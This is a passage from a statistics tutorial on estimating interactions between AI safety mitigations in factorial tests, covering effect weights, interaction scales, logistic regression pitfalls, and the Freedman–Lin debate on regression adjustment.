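The robust standard error in the same output is about 0.034, which gives a 95% interval from −0.132 to +0.002. The equal-weight main effect has an interval from −0.197 to −0.053. A developer who used the equal weights would conclude that the prompt clearly helps, although the evidence that it helps in the planned deployment is borderline.

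Zhao and Ding also show how A's main effect depends on the choice of weights. Raising B's share from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ changes A's main effect by $(\pi'-\pi)$ times the interaction. Here, raising B's share from 50% to 90% adds $0.4\times0.15=0.06$ to A's main effect. If the interaction were zero, the choice of weights would not change the main effect.

Some software sets the weights automatically. Economists often report the average partial effect, which Zhao and Ding show weights the simple effects by the shares of units in the experiment. If the developer had saved money by running the classifier on only a quarter of the test cases, and the four failure rates had stayed the same, A's average partial effect would be −0.1625. That number would depend on the test budget, not on how many users will have the classifier.

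Survey researchers face the same choice in conjoint experiments, where people choose between profiles with randomised attributes, such as descriptions of candidates. They usually estimate the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the change in the probability that someone chooses a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over the joint distribution of the other attributes. A mitigation's main effect is the same kind of average, taken over the other mitigations.

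### Adding a third mitigation

With three mitigations, the coding also changes the meaning of the two-way interaction. Suppose the developer adds a monitor, C, and a larger test gives these failure rates:

| | C off | C on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Interaction of A and B | +0.15 | −0.03 |

The prompt and the classifier fall short of additive without the monitor and do slightly better than additive with it. The saturated regression now has eight coefficients. With 0/1 coding they are:

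| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.40 |
| A | −0.20 |
| B | −0.30 |
| C | −0.30 |
| AB | +0.15 |
| AC | +0.18 |
| BC | +0.26 |
| ABC | −0.18 |

Under 0/1 coding, the AB coefficient of +0.15 is the interaction with C off. With centred factors it would be +0.06, the average of +0.15 and −0.03. With factors coded +1 and −1 it would be a quarter of that average, or +0.015. If the monitor (C) will always be on in deployment, the developer needs the interaction with C on, which is the sum of the AB and ABC coefficients under 0/1 coding: $0.15-0.18=-0.03$. Subtracting 1 from C before fitting the regression makes this value the AB coefficient, so the output also includes its standard error.

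The three-way coefficient measures how much the AB interaction changes when C is switched on. An analyst who reports "the interaction between A and B" from a test of three or more mitigations must therefore state the settings of the other mitigations, or the weights used to average over those settings.

A third factor also limits what a location shift can do. A's main effect is now an average of four simple effects, one for each setting of B and C. Suppose a developer has two products with equal traffic and similar requests, and runs the classifier and the monitor together in one product and neither in the other. The prompt's average effect across the two products is

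$$\tfrac12(-0.20)+\tfrac12(-0.05)=-0.125$$

Half of all traffic has B and half has C, so the natural choice is to subtract one half from each factor. The coefficient on A is then −0.08, which understates the prompt's benefit by more than a third. This happens because the regression weights each of the four combinations of B and C by one quarter, the product of the B and C shares, although two of the combinations never occur in the deployment.

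Zhao and Ding call such weights product weights. With three or more factors, a saturated regression can estimate main effects directly only for weights of this kind, as if the deployment switched each mitigation on or off independently of the others. The reason is visible when A's main effect is written in terms of the 0/1 coefficients:

$$\beta_A+\beta_{AB}\Pr(B)+\beta_{AC}\Pr(C)+\beta_{ABC}\Pr(B\text{ and }C)$$

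Here $\Pr$ is the share of traffic with the mitigation on. The shift sets the last probability to $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, but in the deployment it is $\tfrac12$, so the error is $\tfrac14\beta_{ABC}$, or 0.045. If the three-way interaction were zero, the last term would be zero, and any deployment with the same share for each mitigation would give the same answer. Zhao and Ding prove that this holds for any number of factors when there are no three-way interactions.

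A developer who can't assume that can avoid relying on the shift by fitting a regression with one indicator per cell and no intercept. Its coefficients are the cell averages, to which the developer can apply any weights. The estimated variance of the weighted sum is the sum of the estimated variances of the cell averages, each multiplied by the square of its weight.

### Failures avoided, proportional reductions and odds

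Every interaction so far has been a difference between differences in failure rates. Analysts also measure interactions with ratios. With the monitor off again, the prompt lowers the failure rate from 0.40 to 0.20 without the classifier and from 0.10 to 0.05 with it. It halves failures in both cases, so on the ratio scale the two mitigations do not interact:

$$\frac{\bar Y(11)\,\bar Y(00)}{\bar Y(10)\,\bar Y(01)}=\frac{0.05\times0.40}{0.20\times0.10}=1$$

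A value of 1 means no interaction on this scale. Two safeguards that fail independently produce this value.

The odds of failure are the failure rate divided by one minus the failure rate. The prompt multiplies these odds by 0.375 with the classifier off and by 0.474 with it on, so the ratio of the two odds ratios is about 1.26. With the classifier on, the prompt is therefore slightly less effective on the odds scale, equally effective on the ratio scale, and much less effective in terms of the number of failures avoided.

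These results don't contradict each other, because the scales answer different questions:

| Scale | Question | Value meaning no interaction | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Does the classifier change how many failures the prompt avoids per 100 runs? | 0 | +0.15 |
| Ratio | Does it change the proportion of failures the prompt removes? | 1 | 1.00 |
| Odds | Does it change the factor by which the prompt multiplies the odds of failure? | 1 | 1.26 |

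If both mitigations have some effect, they must interact on at least one scale. When the ratio interaction is absent, the additive interaction equals

$$\frac{\big[\bar Y(10)-\bar Y(00)\big]\big[\bar Y(01)-\bar Y(00)\big]}{\bar Y(00)}=\frac{(-0.20)(-0.30)}{0.40}=+0.15$$

which is zero only if one of the mitigations does nothing. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), a guide for epidemiologists, draws the blunt conclusion that the bare finding of interaction on some scale is uninteresting, because it amounts to saying that both factors have an effect. The formula also shows that two mitigations which each remove a fixed proportion of failures always have a positive additive interaction. The classifier leaves fewer failures for the prompt to halve, so a value of +0.15 is no sign that the two interfere with each other.

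The additive interaction also has a lower limit, because a failure rate cannot be below zero. With failure rates of 0.20 and 0.10 for the single mitigations, the interaction would be +0.10 even if the two together never failed. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the interaction between the marker and the checker was 10.4 points, and it would still have been 10.0 points if the pair had stopped every attack.

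Real data can give opposite signs on the two scales. The tutorial uses figures on lung cancer, smoking and asbestos:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Asbestos adds 0.56 percentage points to a non-smoker's risk and 3.55 points to a smoker's, so the additive interaction is strongly positive. But it multiplies a non-smoker's risk by 6.1 and a smoker's by only 4.7, so the multiplicative interaction is negative, with a ratio of 0.78. A health authority that can afford to remove asbestos from only some homes would save more lives by starting with smokers' homes, whereas ranking homes by risk ratio would put non-smokers' homes first.

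This is the main argument for the additive scale, and it also applies to a developer who wants to prevent as many failures as possible. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work in epidemiology favours this scale, partly because it shows how much disease an intervention could prevent. But researchers seldom report interaction on it. The tutorial cites a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% assessed some form of interaction and only one gave an additive measure. The tutorial recommends reporting interaction on both scales.

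Safety tests usually use requests far more dangerous than ordinary traffic, and the ratio scale has the advantage that the same proportional reductions could hold in both. If ordinary traffic had a failure rate of 0.4% without mitigations, an additive interaction of +0.15 would be impossible there, but the same proportional reductions would give an additive interaction of +0.0015. Some meta-analyses have found that ratios vary less between studies than differences do, though according to the tutorial this may only reflect lower statistical power. A developer would need failure rates from ordinary traffic to know whether the prompt still halves failures there.

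The ratio interaction also has a drawback, because its size depends on whether the analyst counts failures or safe runs. It is 1 for failures but 0.79 for safe runs, whose rates are 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Switching from failures to safe runs reverses the sign of the additive interaction but leaves its size unchanged, and it turns the ratio of odds ratios into its reciprocal.

The choice of scale also affects planning, because the event rate researchers should expect in the combined-treatment group depends on the scale on which they assume no interaction (Walter and Belo, 2023, *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*). A developer who had tested the prompt and the classifier only separately would predict a combined failure rate of 0.05 on the ratio scale, 0.04 on the odds scale and an impossible −0.10 on the additive scale.

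### Logistic regression and the sign of its interaction

Analysts often use logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It models the logarithm of the odds, called the logit:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y_i=1)}{1-\Pr(Y_i=1)}=\gamma_0+\gamma_AA_i+\gamma_BB_i+\gamma_{AB}A_iB_i$$

Without covariates (extra variables such as the type of request), this saturated regression has four coefficients for four cells, so it also reproduces the observed failure rates exactly. A homework problem in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) is to prove the simplest case, in which the coefficient on a single on/off factor is the difference between two groups' logits. In the running example, the coefficients are −0.41, −0.98, −1.79 and +0.23, and $e^{0.23}$ is the ratio of odds ratios, 1.26. With covariates, the regression no longer reproduces the cell rates exactly, and Freedman showed that randomisation does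 not then justify the logistic model.

The logistic coefficient and the additive interaction can have different signs. Suppose the three other rates stay the same and only the failure rate with both mitigations on changes:

| Failure rate with both on | Additive interaction | Ratio interaction | Ratio of odds ratios | Logistic coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.15 | 1.00 | 1.26 | +0.23 |
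| 0.04 | +0.14 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.03 | +0.13 | 0.60 | 0.74 | −0.30 |

Two fewer failures in 100 runs change the logistic coefficient from positive to negative but barely affect the additive interaction. Together, the two mitigations prevent 37 failures per 100 runs, while their separate effects add up to 50, so it would be wrong to read the logistic coefficient of −0.30 as proof that the pair prevents more failures than the sum of its parts.

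Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, made this misreading well known. Economists were treating the coefficient on the product term, or a simple transformation of it, as the interaction's effect on the probability of the outcome. Ai and Norton showed that the true effect can have the opposite sign and that standard software did not calculate its statistical significance. For two on/off factors and no covariates, the effect they recommend calculating is the additive interaction, which is found by converting the four fitted logits to probabilities and taking the difference between differences.

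Norton, Wang and Ai's *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* describes a search of 13 economics journals that found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 with interaction terms in nonlinear models. None interpreted the interaction coefficient correctly. Mize examined 53 articles published in the *American Sociological Review* between 2004 and 2016, and 50 of them made the mistake of judging the interaction's significance from the product term alone. Norton and colleagues also explain that exponentiating the interaction coefficient gives a ratio of two odds ratios, not an odds ratio as is commonly believed.

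The blog Data Colada argues that the additive interaction is not always the right target. It separates "conceptual" interactions, in which one factor alters the influence of another, from "mechanical" ones, which arise because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. Its example is a text message to the parents of students who miss homework. The message has little effect on the chance of an A for students who were going to get one anyway, even if it makes them work harder. A researcher who wants to predict grades should include this ceiling effect, but one who uses grades only as a proxy for effort should prefer the logistic coefficient.

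When testing mitigations, developers usually care about harmful outcomes themselves rather than as a proxy for something else, which favours the additive scale. The logistic coefficient isolates the conceptual interaction only if the logistic curve correctly describes how influences combine. Analysts can't test that assumption with four failure rates, because the saturated regression fits them perfectly whatever curve they choose. In the running example, a regression on the logarithm of the failure rate also fits perfectly, and its interaction coefficient is zero.

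Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, raised a different objection to Ai and Norton, arguing that tests of these effects are not necessarily informative. With covariates, the additive interaction differs between cases, and the average can hide the fact that some values are positive and others negative. A saturated regression without covariates avoids this problem because it yields only one additive interaction.

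Statistical significance also depends on the scale. The 95% interval for the additive interaction just excludes zero. The usual large-sample formulas give intervals from 0.32 to 3.11 for the ratio interaction and from 0.35 to 4.54 for the ratio of odds ratios, and both extend well to either side of 1. These formulas are only roughly accurate here because the cell with both mitigations on has only five failures. If a cell has no failures, its logit is minus infinity and the saturated logistic regression has no finite solution. This would happen with the full stack in the test by Chen and colleagues.

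### Deciding whether to add a mitigation

A developer who already runs A and is considering B needs B's simple effect with A on. Under 0/1 coding, this effect is $\beta_B+\beta_{AB}$. In the running example it is $-0.30+0.15=-0.15$, with a 95% interval from −0.240 to −0.060. Adding the classifier would prevent about 15 failures per 100 requests like those in the test.

The interaction alone doesn't determine whether adding the classifier to the prompt prevents more failures. If the failure rate had been 0.40 with neither mitigation, 0.20 with the prompt alone, 0.25 with the classifier alone and 0.20 with both, the interaction would still be +0.15, but adding the classifier to the prompt would prevent nothing.

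The benefit then has to exceed the cost. Let $H$ be the number of requests per month that resemble the test cases, $L$ the loss from each failure, $G$ the number of harmless requests, $c$ the cost of wrongly refusing one, and $K$ the monthly cost of running B. Let $R(ab)$ be the share of harmless requests that the system refuses with A at setting $a$ and B at setting $b$. Adding B is worthwhile if

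$$H\,L\,\big[\bar Y(10)-\bar Y(11)\big]>G\,c\,\big[R(11)-R(10)\big]+K$$

Suppose a system receives 1,000 dangerous requests and a million harmless ones per month, and the classifier raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.1 percentage points. It then prevents 150 failures and causes 1,000 wrongful refusals. Even if it cost nothing to run, it would be worth adding only if preventing one failure justified about seven wrongful refusals.

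The developer also has to measure refusals with A on, because refusal rates measured for each defence separately can give a wrong estimate for the combination. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares a stack of defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) with an estimate built from measurements of each defence alone. The estimated false-refusal rate was 0.60, but the stack's measured rate was 0.83.

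Any other mitigation that will be running should also be on for the comparison. If the monitor C will always be on, adding the classifier to the prompt lowers the failure rate from 0.08 to 0.01, which prevents 7 failures per 100 requests instead of 15.

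## Freedman's critique of regression adjustment and how far it reaches

So far the regression has contained only the mitigations. Many analysts would also add covariates that the mitigations can't affect, such as a test case's difficulty or category of harm, hoping to reduce noise in the estimates. In two 2008 papers, David Freedman criticised analysts who regress the outcome on treatments and covariates and trust the default output. *On regression adjustments to experimental data* dealt with one treatment group and one control group, and *On Regression Adjustments in Experiments with Several Treatments* extended the results to three groups.

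The regression output relies on a model in which each treatment and covariate has the same effect on every unit's outcome and everything else is random error, but randomisation doesn't guarantee these assumptions. In Neyman's framework, effects can differ from unit to unit, and only the assignment is random. Freedman concluded that the adjusted estimate is biased in small samples, that adjustment can reduce precision, and that the ordinary standard errors are wrong.

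### Bias in small samples

Adjustment corrects a group's average outcome for the group's luck in the draw. If $\bar x_A$ is the average covariate in group A, $\bar x$ the average over all units and $\hat q$ the estimated slope of the outcome on the covariate, the adjusted average is

$$\hat Y_A-\hat q\,(\bar x_A-\bar x)$$

Over all possible assignments, $\bar x_A-\bar x$ averages to zero. If the slope were fixed in advance, the correction would average to zero too. But the analyst estimates the slope from the same experiment, so it changes with the assignment, and the product of the slope and $\bar x_A-\bar x$ need not average to zero.

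Freedman illustrated this with a trial of six subjects. One subject gets treatment A, one gets B and four get C.

| Subjects | Outcome under A | Under B | Under C | Covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| One | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

B raises every subject's outcome by 1 compared with A, but Freedman reported that the adjusted estimate of B minus A averages −1.386, which has the wrong sign.

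That figure comes from an incomplete count. Freedman averaged over 15 assignments, the number of ways to choose the four subjects who get C. But either of the remaining two can be the one who gets A, so there are 30 assignments. Swapping those two subjects reverses the error in B minus A, and the average over all 30 is exactly +1. The bias is nonetheless real, and it appears in the comparisons with C:

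| Comparison | Truth | Freedman's average (15 assignments) | Average over all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | +1 | −1.386 | +1.000 |
| C minus A | +2 | −0.477 | +0.716 |
| C minus B | +1 | +0.909 | −0.284 |

With one subject each in A and B, only the four subjects in C determine the slope. If the subject with covariate 4 is in C, the slope is between ⅓ and 1. If that subject is in A or B, the slope is always −1, and the regression adds 4 to an outcome that was already the highest in its group. This correlation between the slope and the random assignment causes the bias.

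Six subjects is an extreme case. Freedman proved that the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of units, while the standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Quadrupling the size of a test cuts the bias to a quarter and the standard error to a half, so in a large test the bias is small compared with the standard error.

### Loss of precision

The loss of precision can persist no matter how large the experiment is. In Freedman's example, three groups of equal size receive treatments A, B and C, and the analyst wants to compare C with A. Outcomes under the three treatments are uncorrelated, and the covariate is their sum, scaled to have a variance of 1. Freedman showed that adjustment makes the comparison less precise if the outcomes under B account for more than two thirds of that variance.

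Suppose the outcomes under B account for 0.8 of the covariate's variance, and the outcomes under A and C for 0.1 each. The ideal slope is then 0.8 in group B and 0.1 in the other two. The usual regression fits one slope to all three groups, and B raises it to ⅓. That is far too steep for A and C, so adjustment adds noise to the comparison between them, even though B is not part of it. The variance of the estimated difference between C and A rises from $0.40/n$ without adjustment to $0.67/n$ with it.

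### Wrong ordinary standard errors

Another of Freedman's three-group examples shows that the ordinary standard error can be wrong in either direction. A quarter of the units get A, a quarter get C and half get B. The outcomes have a variance of 1 under each treatment and are uncorrelated with each other and with the covariate. The true variance of the estimated difference between C and A is $6/n$, but the usual formula gives $8/n$. If the variance under B falls to ¼, the true variance is still $6/n$, but the usual formula gives $5/n$.

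The ordinary formula pools the residuals from all three groups, so a change in B alters the margin of error for a comparison of A and C. The robust formula uses only the variances in A and C and gives $8/n$ both times. That is too large for the same reason that Neyman's estimate always is, because it omits a term that can't be estimated from the data.

### Lin's reply

Lin (2013), in *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data*, worked within Freedman's framework and reached a much milder conclusion. Lin showed that two changes to the usual regression deal with the problems of precision and standard errors in large samples. The analyst includes every interaction between treatment and covariate, which gives each group its own slope, and uses robust standard errors.

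With separate slopes, adjustment can't reduce precision in large samples, even if the true relationship between covariate and outcome is far from linear. Least squares finds the slope that leaves the least variation within each group, and that slope can be zero, which is the same as no adjustment. A common slope is a compromise between groups. In Freedman's example with the slope of ⅓, separate slopes reduce the variance from $0.40/n$ to $0.34/n$.

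The error from using a common slope also depends on group sizes. In one of Lin's examples, the right slopes are 10 in group A and 2 in group B, and A has nine times as many units. If A's average covariate is 1 below the overall average, B's must be 9 above it. The right correction adds 10 to A's average outcome and subtracts 18 from B's, which raises the difference (A minus B) by 28. Because most units are in A, the common slope is about 9.2, and using it for both groups raises the difference by 92 instead. With two groups of equal size, the errors in the two corrections cancel.

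Lin also simulated 1,000 subjects under conditions chosen to be bad for adjustment, with slopes of opposite sign in the two groups. These are the standard deviations of the estimated effect over 40,000 random assignments:

| Share in the treatment group | No adjustment | Common slope | Separate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.093 | 0.171 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.099 |

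Adjusting with a common slope nearly doubles the noise in the first row and reduces it only when the groups are equal in size. Adjusting with separate slopes reduces the noise in all three rows, even though the true relationship is exponential.

Robust standard errors are valid in large samples whichever version the analyst uses, meaning they are either right or too large. Freedman had proved that with two groups of equal size, the usual adjustment can't reduce precision in large samples and the ordinary standard error is safe. His summaries left this out. He wrote that because randomisation does not justify the models, "almost anything can happen". Lin calls that too nihilistic in *Regression adjustment in randomized experiments*, a post on a World Bank blog. In a large two-group trial, using a common slope can reduce precision only if one group has more than three quarters of the subjects,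 or if the covariate covaries more with the size of the effect than with the expected outcome.

### What remains of the small-sample charge

Lin's regression is still biased in small samples. Lin estimated the main part of this bias in a trial of financial incentives for college students, with 58 men in one group and 99 in the other. The estimate was −0.0002 grade points, against a standard error of 0.146.

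In *Exact Bias Correction for Linear Adjustment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Chang, Middleton and Aronow (2021) derived formulas that estimate the bias from regression adjustment without bias of their own, so subtracting the result leaves an unbiased estimate. They tested the formulas on simulated trials of 24 units, designed to make the bias large. In one simulation, the correction reduced the root mean squared error of Lin's estimate from 0.754 to 0.570. In another, it raised the error from 0.284 to 0.439 because the correction is itself noisy.

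Intervals did worse than point estimates in that second trial, and with so few units the standard error is a bigger problem than the bias. The nominal 95% interval around Lin's estimate covered the true value 76% of the time. Centring the same-width interval on the corrected estimate reduced coverage to 47%, and a new standard error with a small-sample adjustment raised it to 93%.

In *Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Abadie, Ghadiri and colleagues (2025) instead adjust each unit's outcome with a slope estimated from the other units, so a unit's outcome can't influence its own adjustment. The resulting estimator is exactly unbiased and, in large samples, as precise as Lin's. They also shrink the slopes towards zero, which limits the influence of units with unusual covariates. Both papers cover one treatment and one control,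 so a developer with four cells would have to adapt their formulas.

*Regression adjustment in completely randomized experiments with many covariates* (2023) considers Freedman's criticisms fully resolved when the number of covariates stays fixed as the experiment grows. If the number of covariates grows with the experiment, the bias can become too large to ignore.

### Ordinary standard errors in a factorial safety test

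Freedman's analysis applies to the running example because its four cells are mutually exclusive treatments. Without covariates there is no slope to estimate, so the bias disappears, as the proof for the saturated regression showed, and there is no adjustment that could reduce precision. The problem with ordinary standard errors remains, since it arose in Freedman's example even though the covariate was useless.

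The table compares the two kinds of standard error for failure rates of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. It leaves out small-sample divisors, which would change the figures by about 1% at most.

| Cases in each cell (neither, A, B, both) | Effect | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | Interaction | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | A with B off | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | A with B on | 0.052 | 0.037 |
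| 250, 50, 50, 50 | Interaction | 0.109 | 0.083 |
| 50, 50, 50, 250 | Interaction | 0.076 | 0.100 |

When the cells are the same size, the two standard errors of the interaction agree, as Lu noted, because the ordinary formula replaces the four cell variances with their average and the interaction weights all four cells equally. A's simple effect with B off uses only the two cells with the highest failure rates, whose outcomes vary more than average, so the ordinary standard error is too small. An interval built from it would cover the true effect about 89% of the time instead of 95%. With B on, the ordinary interval for the safety prompt's effect is 40% too wide.

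A developer can therefore find that the two standard errors agree for the interaction and still report the wrong margin of error for the simple effects in the same output.

Unequal cell sizes affect the interaction's standard error too. A developer might run most cases without mitigations to measure the baseline well. The largest cell then has the highest variance and dominates the pooled variance, so the ordinary standard error is 0.109 when 0.083 would be enough. If most cases run with both mitigations on, as they might in a test on a live system, the pooled variance is too low. The estimate of 0.15 would then be 2.0 ordinary standard errors from zero but only 1.5 robust ones, and the developer could report an interaction that the data don't support.

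### Adjusting for the difficulty of test cases

Covariates are useful in safety tests because some requests are much more likely than others to draw a harmful answer. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Covariate adjustment in multi-armed, possibly factorial experiments*, extended Lin's results to any number of cells. The developer first centres the covariate by subtracting its average over all 400 cases, which gives $\tilde x_i=x_i-\bar x$, and then interacts it with every cell:

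$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_AA_i+\beta_BB_i+\beta_{AB}A_iB_i+\tilde x_i\big(\gamma_0+\gamma_AA_i+\gamma_BB_i+\gamma_{AB}A_iB_i\big)+e_i$$

The second half of the regression gives each cell its own slope, and $\beta_{AB}$ remains the estimate of the average interaction. Suppose that half the cases are hard and half are easy, and that the random assignment put slightly too many hard cases in one cell and too few in another:

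| Cell | Hard cases with harm | Easy cases with harm | Raw failure rate | Adjusted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33 of 55 | 7 of 45 | 0.40 | 0.378 |
| A only | 17 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| B only | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Both | 4 of 45 | 1 of 55 | 0.05 | 0.054 |

For a hard-or-easy covariate, the regression averages the hard-case and easy-case failure rates in each cell, weighting them by the shares of hard and easy cases in the whole test, which is called poststratification. This lowers the interaction from 0.150 to 0.131 and its robust standard error from 0.074 to 0.068. Running 16% more cases would reduce the standard error by about the same amount.

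Harm categories work the same way, with an indicator for each category except one. Poststratification also avoids the bias that Freedman found. Lin notes that, conditional on the number of cases of each type in each cell, the poststratified estimate is unbiased, while the raw difference can be biased. This holds only if every cell contains cases of every type.

Failing to centre the covariate changes what the coefficient means. If hard cases are coded 1 and easy ones 0, $\beta_{AB}$ is the interaction among easy cases only, which is 0.094, compared with 0.169 among hard cases. The covariate must also be something the mitigations can't change, such as an older model's failure rate on the same request. Answer length is unsuitable because a safety prompt may shorten answers, and adjusting for length would then remove part of the prompt's effect.

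Analysts often add the covariate without interactions, which gives all the cells a common slope. Zhao and Ding show that this is guaranteed not to reduce precision only if the true slopes are equal. Equal slopes are unlikely when mitigations are effective. In the example, hard cases fail 44 percentage points more often than easy ones with no mitigations, but only 7 points more often with both, because so few failures are left. A common slope would leave the interaction at 0.150, since its corrections to the two unbalanced cells cancel.

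Fitting separate slopes for each combination of mitigations requires many more coefficients as mitigations are added. With five harm categories, three mitigations need 40 coefficients and five need 160. Zhao and Ding warn that the estimates from such a regression can be very noisy in a moderate sample. A common slope may do better there if effects don't differ much between types of case. As a compromise, they recommend restricted least squares, in which the analyst forces some of the slopes to be equal. As long as the restrictions affect only the slopes, and the regression keeps every interaction between mitigations, the estimates still approach the true effects in large samples even if the restrictions are wrong.

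The choice between common and separate slopes also arises in more complicated designs. *Causal inference in two-sided randomization designs* (2026) applies both versions to four-cell experiments in which each outcome belongs to a pair of units, using standard errors that allow for correlation on both sides.

Adjustment also gives the analyst more choices, which is a problem when results are borderline. Here, adjustment moved the interval for the interaction from (0.006, 0.294), which excludes zero, to (−0.003, 0.265), which includes it. The two analyses barely differ as evidence, but a developer who chose between them after seeing the results could report whichever conclusion was more convenient. Lin considers this danger, along with transparency, the strongest reason for Freedman's preference for unadjusted estimates. A developer can guard against it by choosing the covariates before the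 test and publishing the raw failure rates first, as Freedman advised.

### Logistic regression with covariates

Lin's reply concerns linear regression, not the logistic regression that analysts often use for yes-or-no outcomes. The saturated logistic regression still reproduces the four failure rates when it has no covariates, but Freedman found that adding them creates a problem that doesn't shrink as the experiment grows.

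Freedman (2008), in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, simulated experiments that assigned a quarter of the subjects to control and the rest to treatment. About half of the subjects would succeed without treatment and about 72% with it. The covariate in the logistic regression helped predict who would benefit. With 5,000 subjects, the true difference in log odds between the groups was 0.939, but the coefficient on treatment averaged 1.134. With a different covariate, the coefficient was around 3 and the true difference was around 1.

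Part of the gap would exist even if the logistic model were true. The coefficient describes the change in log odds for cases with the same covariate value, and the log odds of an average failure rate differ from the average of the log odds. Suppose that half of all cases are hard and half are easy, and that each of two mitigations always divides the odds of failure by 3:

| Cell | Hard cases | Easy cases | All cases |
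|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.143 |

A divides the odds of failure by 3 among hard cases and also among easy ones. Over all cases, it lowers the failure rate from 0.50 to 0.30, which divides the odds by only 2.33. Freedman proved that whenever the model is true and the covariate matters, the coefficient is further from zero than the difference in log odds for the whole group.

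The interaction changes as well. A logistic regression that includes difficulty gives an interaction coefficient of zero, because the two mitigations multiply the odds independently within each type of case. Omitting difficulty changes the coefficient to −0.10. Both values are correct, but the first describes the interaction within each type of case and the second describes it over all cases. An analyst who compared them might mistakenly think that difficulty had been distorting the result. The additive interaction over all cases is +0.043 whether or not the analyst records difficulty.

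Robust standard errors don't solve this problem. They measure how much the coefficient varies across random assignments, but a coefficient can vary little and still converge to a value other than the one the analyst wants. Freedman had raised the same objection to robust standard errors in general. Lin replied that it doesn't apply to linear adjustment, because the estimate approaches the true average effect as the sample grows, even if the model is wrong.

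An analyst can still use logistic regression to make predictions. The method has three steps:

1. Fit the logistic regression with the covariates.
2. Use it to predict every case's probability of failure in each cell, including the cells where the case did not run.
3. Average the predictions for each cell over all cases, and calculate the effects from these averages.

In Freedman's simulation with 5,000 subjects, this method gave an average estimate of 0.937, and the true value was 0.939. He proved that its error vanishes in large samples even when the logistic model is wrong. It works because logistic regression makes the average prediction for the cases that ran in a group equal that group's observed rate, and randomisation makes those cases resemble the rest. Freedman's proof covers one treatment and one control, but a saturated logistic regression has the same property in every cell,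 so the argument should carry over to a factorial test. It doesn't carry over to probit regression, which lacks the property and for which Freedman found a small error that remains in large samples.

*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) places Lin's regression in a wider family of methods that includes nonlinear adjustment. For a developer who wants to know failures avoided per 100 requests, Lin's linear regression is simpler because its output gives $\beta_{AB}$ and its robust standard error directly. Freedman also thought linear regression might be safer for adjusting yes-or-no outcomes. It can predict a slightly negative probability for an individual case, but its estimates of average effects remain valid in large samples.

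## Omitted interactions, untested combinations and statistical precision

A saturated regression includes every interaction term and needs data from every combination of mitigations. Analysts often drop the interactions to gain precision, and experimenters often skip some combinations to save money. Statisticians have argued since 1935 about whether main effects are worth estimating when interactions exist.

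### Neyman and Yates

In *Complex Experiments*, Yates (1935) argued for factorial designs using the example of two researchers working on a new crop. One tests fertilisers on what seems to be the best variety. Three years later the other reports that a different variety is better, and nobody knows whether the fertiliser results apply to it. A factorial experiment would have settled this, and every plot would have provided data on both fertilisers and varieties. Yates estimated that one factorial experiment on three fertilisers, using 54 plots, would measure the main effects 50% more efficiently than three separate experiments of 18 plots each.

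Yates summarised such experiments by their main effects. In a trial on peas, nitrogen raised the total yield by 47.8 units without potash and by 19.6 with it, and Yates gave its main effect as the average, 33.7.

Neyman objected in the discussion of the paper, and Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) trace the debate from there in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. Neyman held that experimenters want to know simple effects, which a factorial experiment had little power to detect, and that two-factor interactions were "practically undetectable". He constructed a case in which the test did not find an existing interaction significant, and the simple effects were quite different from the main effects.

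Yates replied that nobody had claimed that simple effects and main effects were identical. He added that the objection was self-refuting, because only a factorial experiment can reveal an interaction. He also thought Neyman had exaggerated the problem, because researchers learn about interactions from a series of experiments. Two years later he criticised experimenters who vary one factor and guess at the rest.

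Each was right about a different use of the results. A developer who knows that the classifier will always be on needs the safety prompt's simple effect. A developer who doesn't yet know which other mitigations will run can sensibly start with an average over the possibilities, which only a factorial test can supply. Walwyn and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers must state their objectives before choosing an analysis. But Neyman's worry about detection applies to both developers. With 100 cases per cell, a test would find a true interaction of 0.15 statistically significant only about 53% of the time.

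### What a regression without the interaction estimates

An additive regression has a term for each mitigation but none for their interaction:

$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_AA_i+\beta_BB_i+e_i$$

Zhao and Ding show that its coefficient on A is still a weighted average of A's two simple effects, but the sizes of the cells determine the weights. With $N_{ab}$ cases in the cell with A at $a$ and B at $b$, the weight on A's effect with B off is

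$$\frac{1/N_{01}+1/N_{11}}{1/N_{00}+1/N_{10}+1/N_{01}+1/N_{11}}$$

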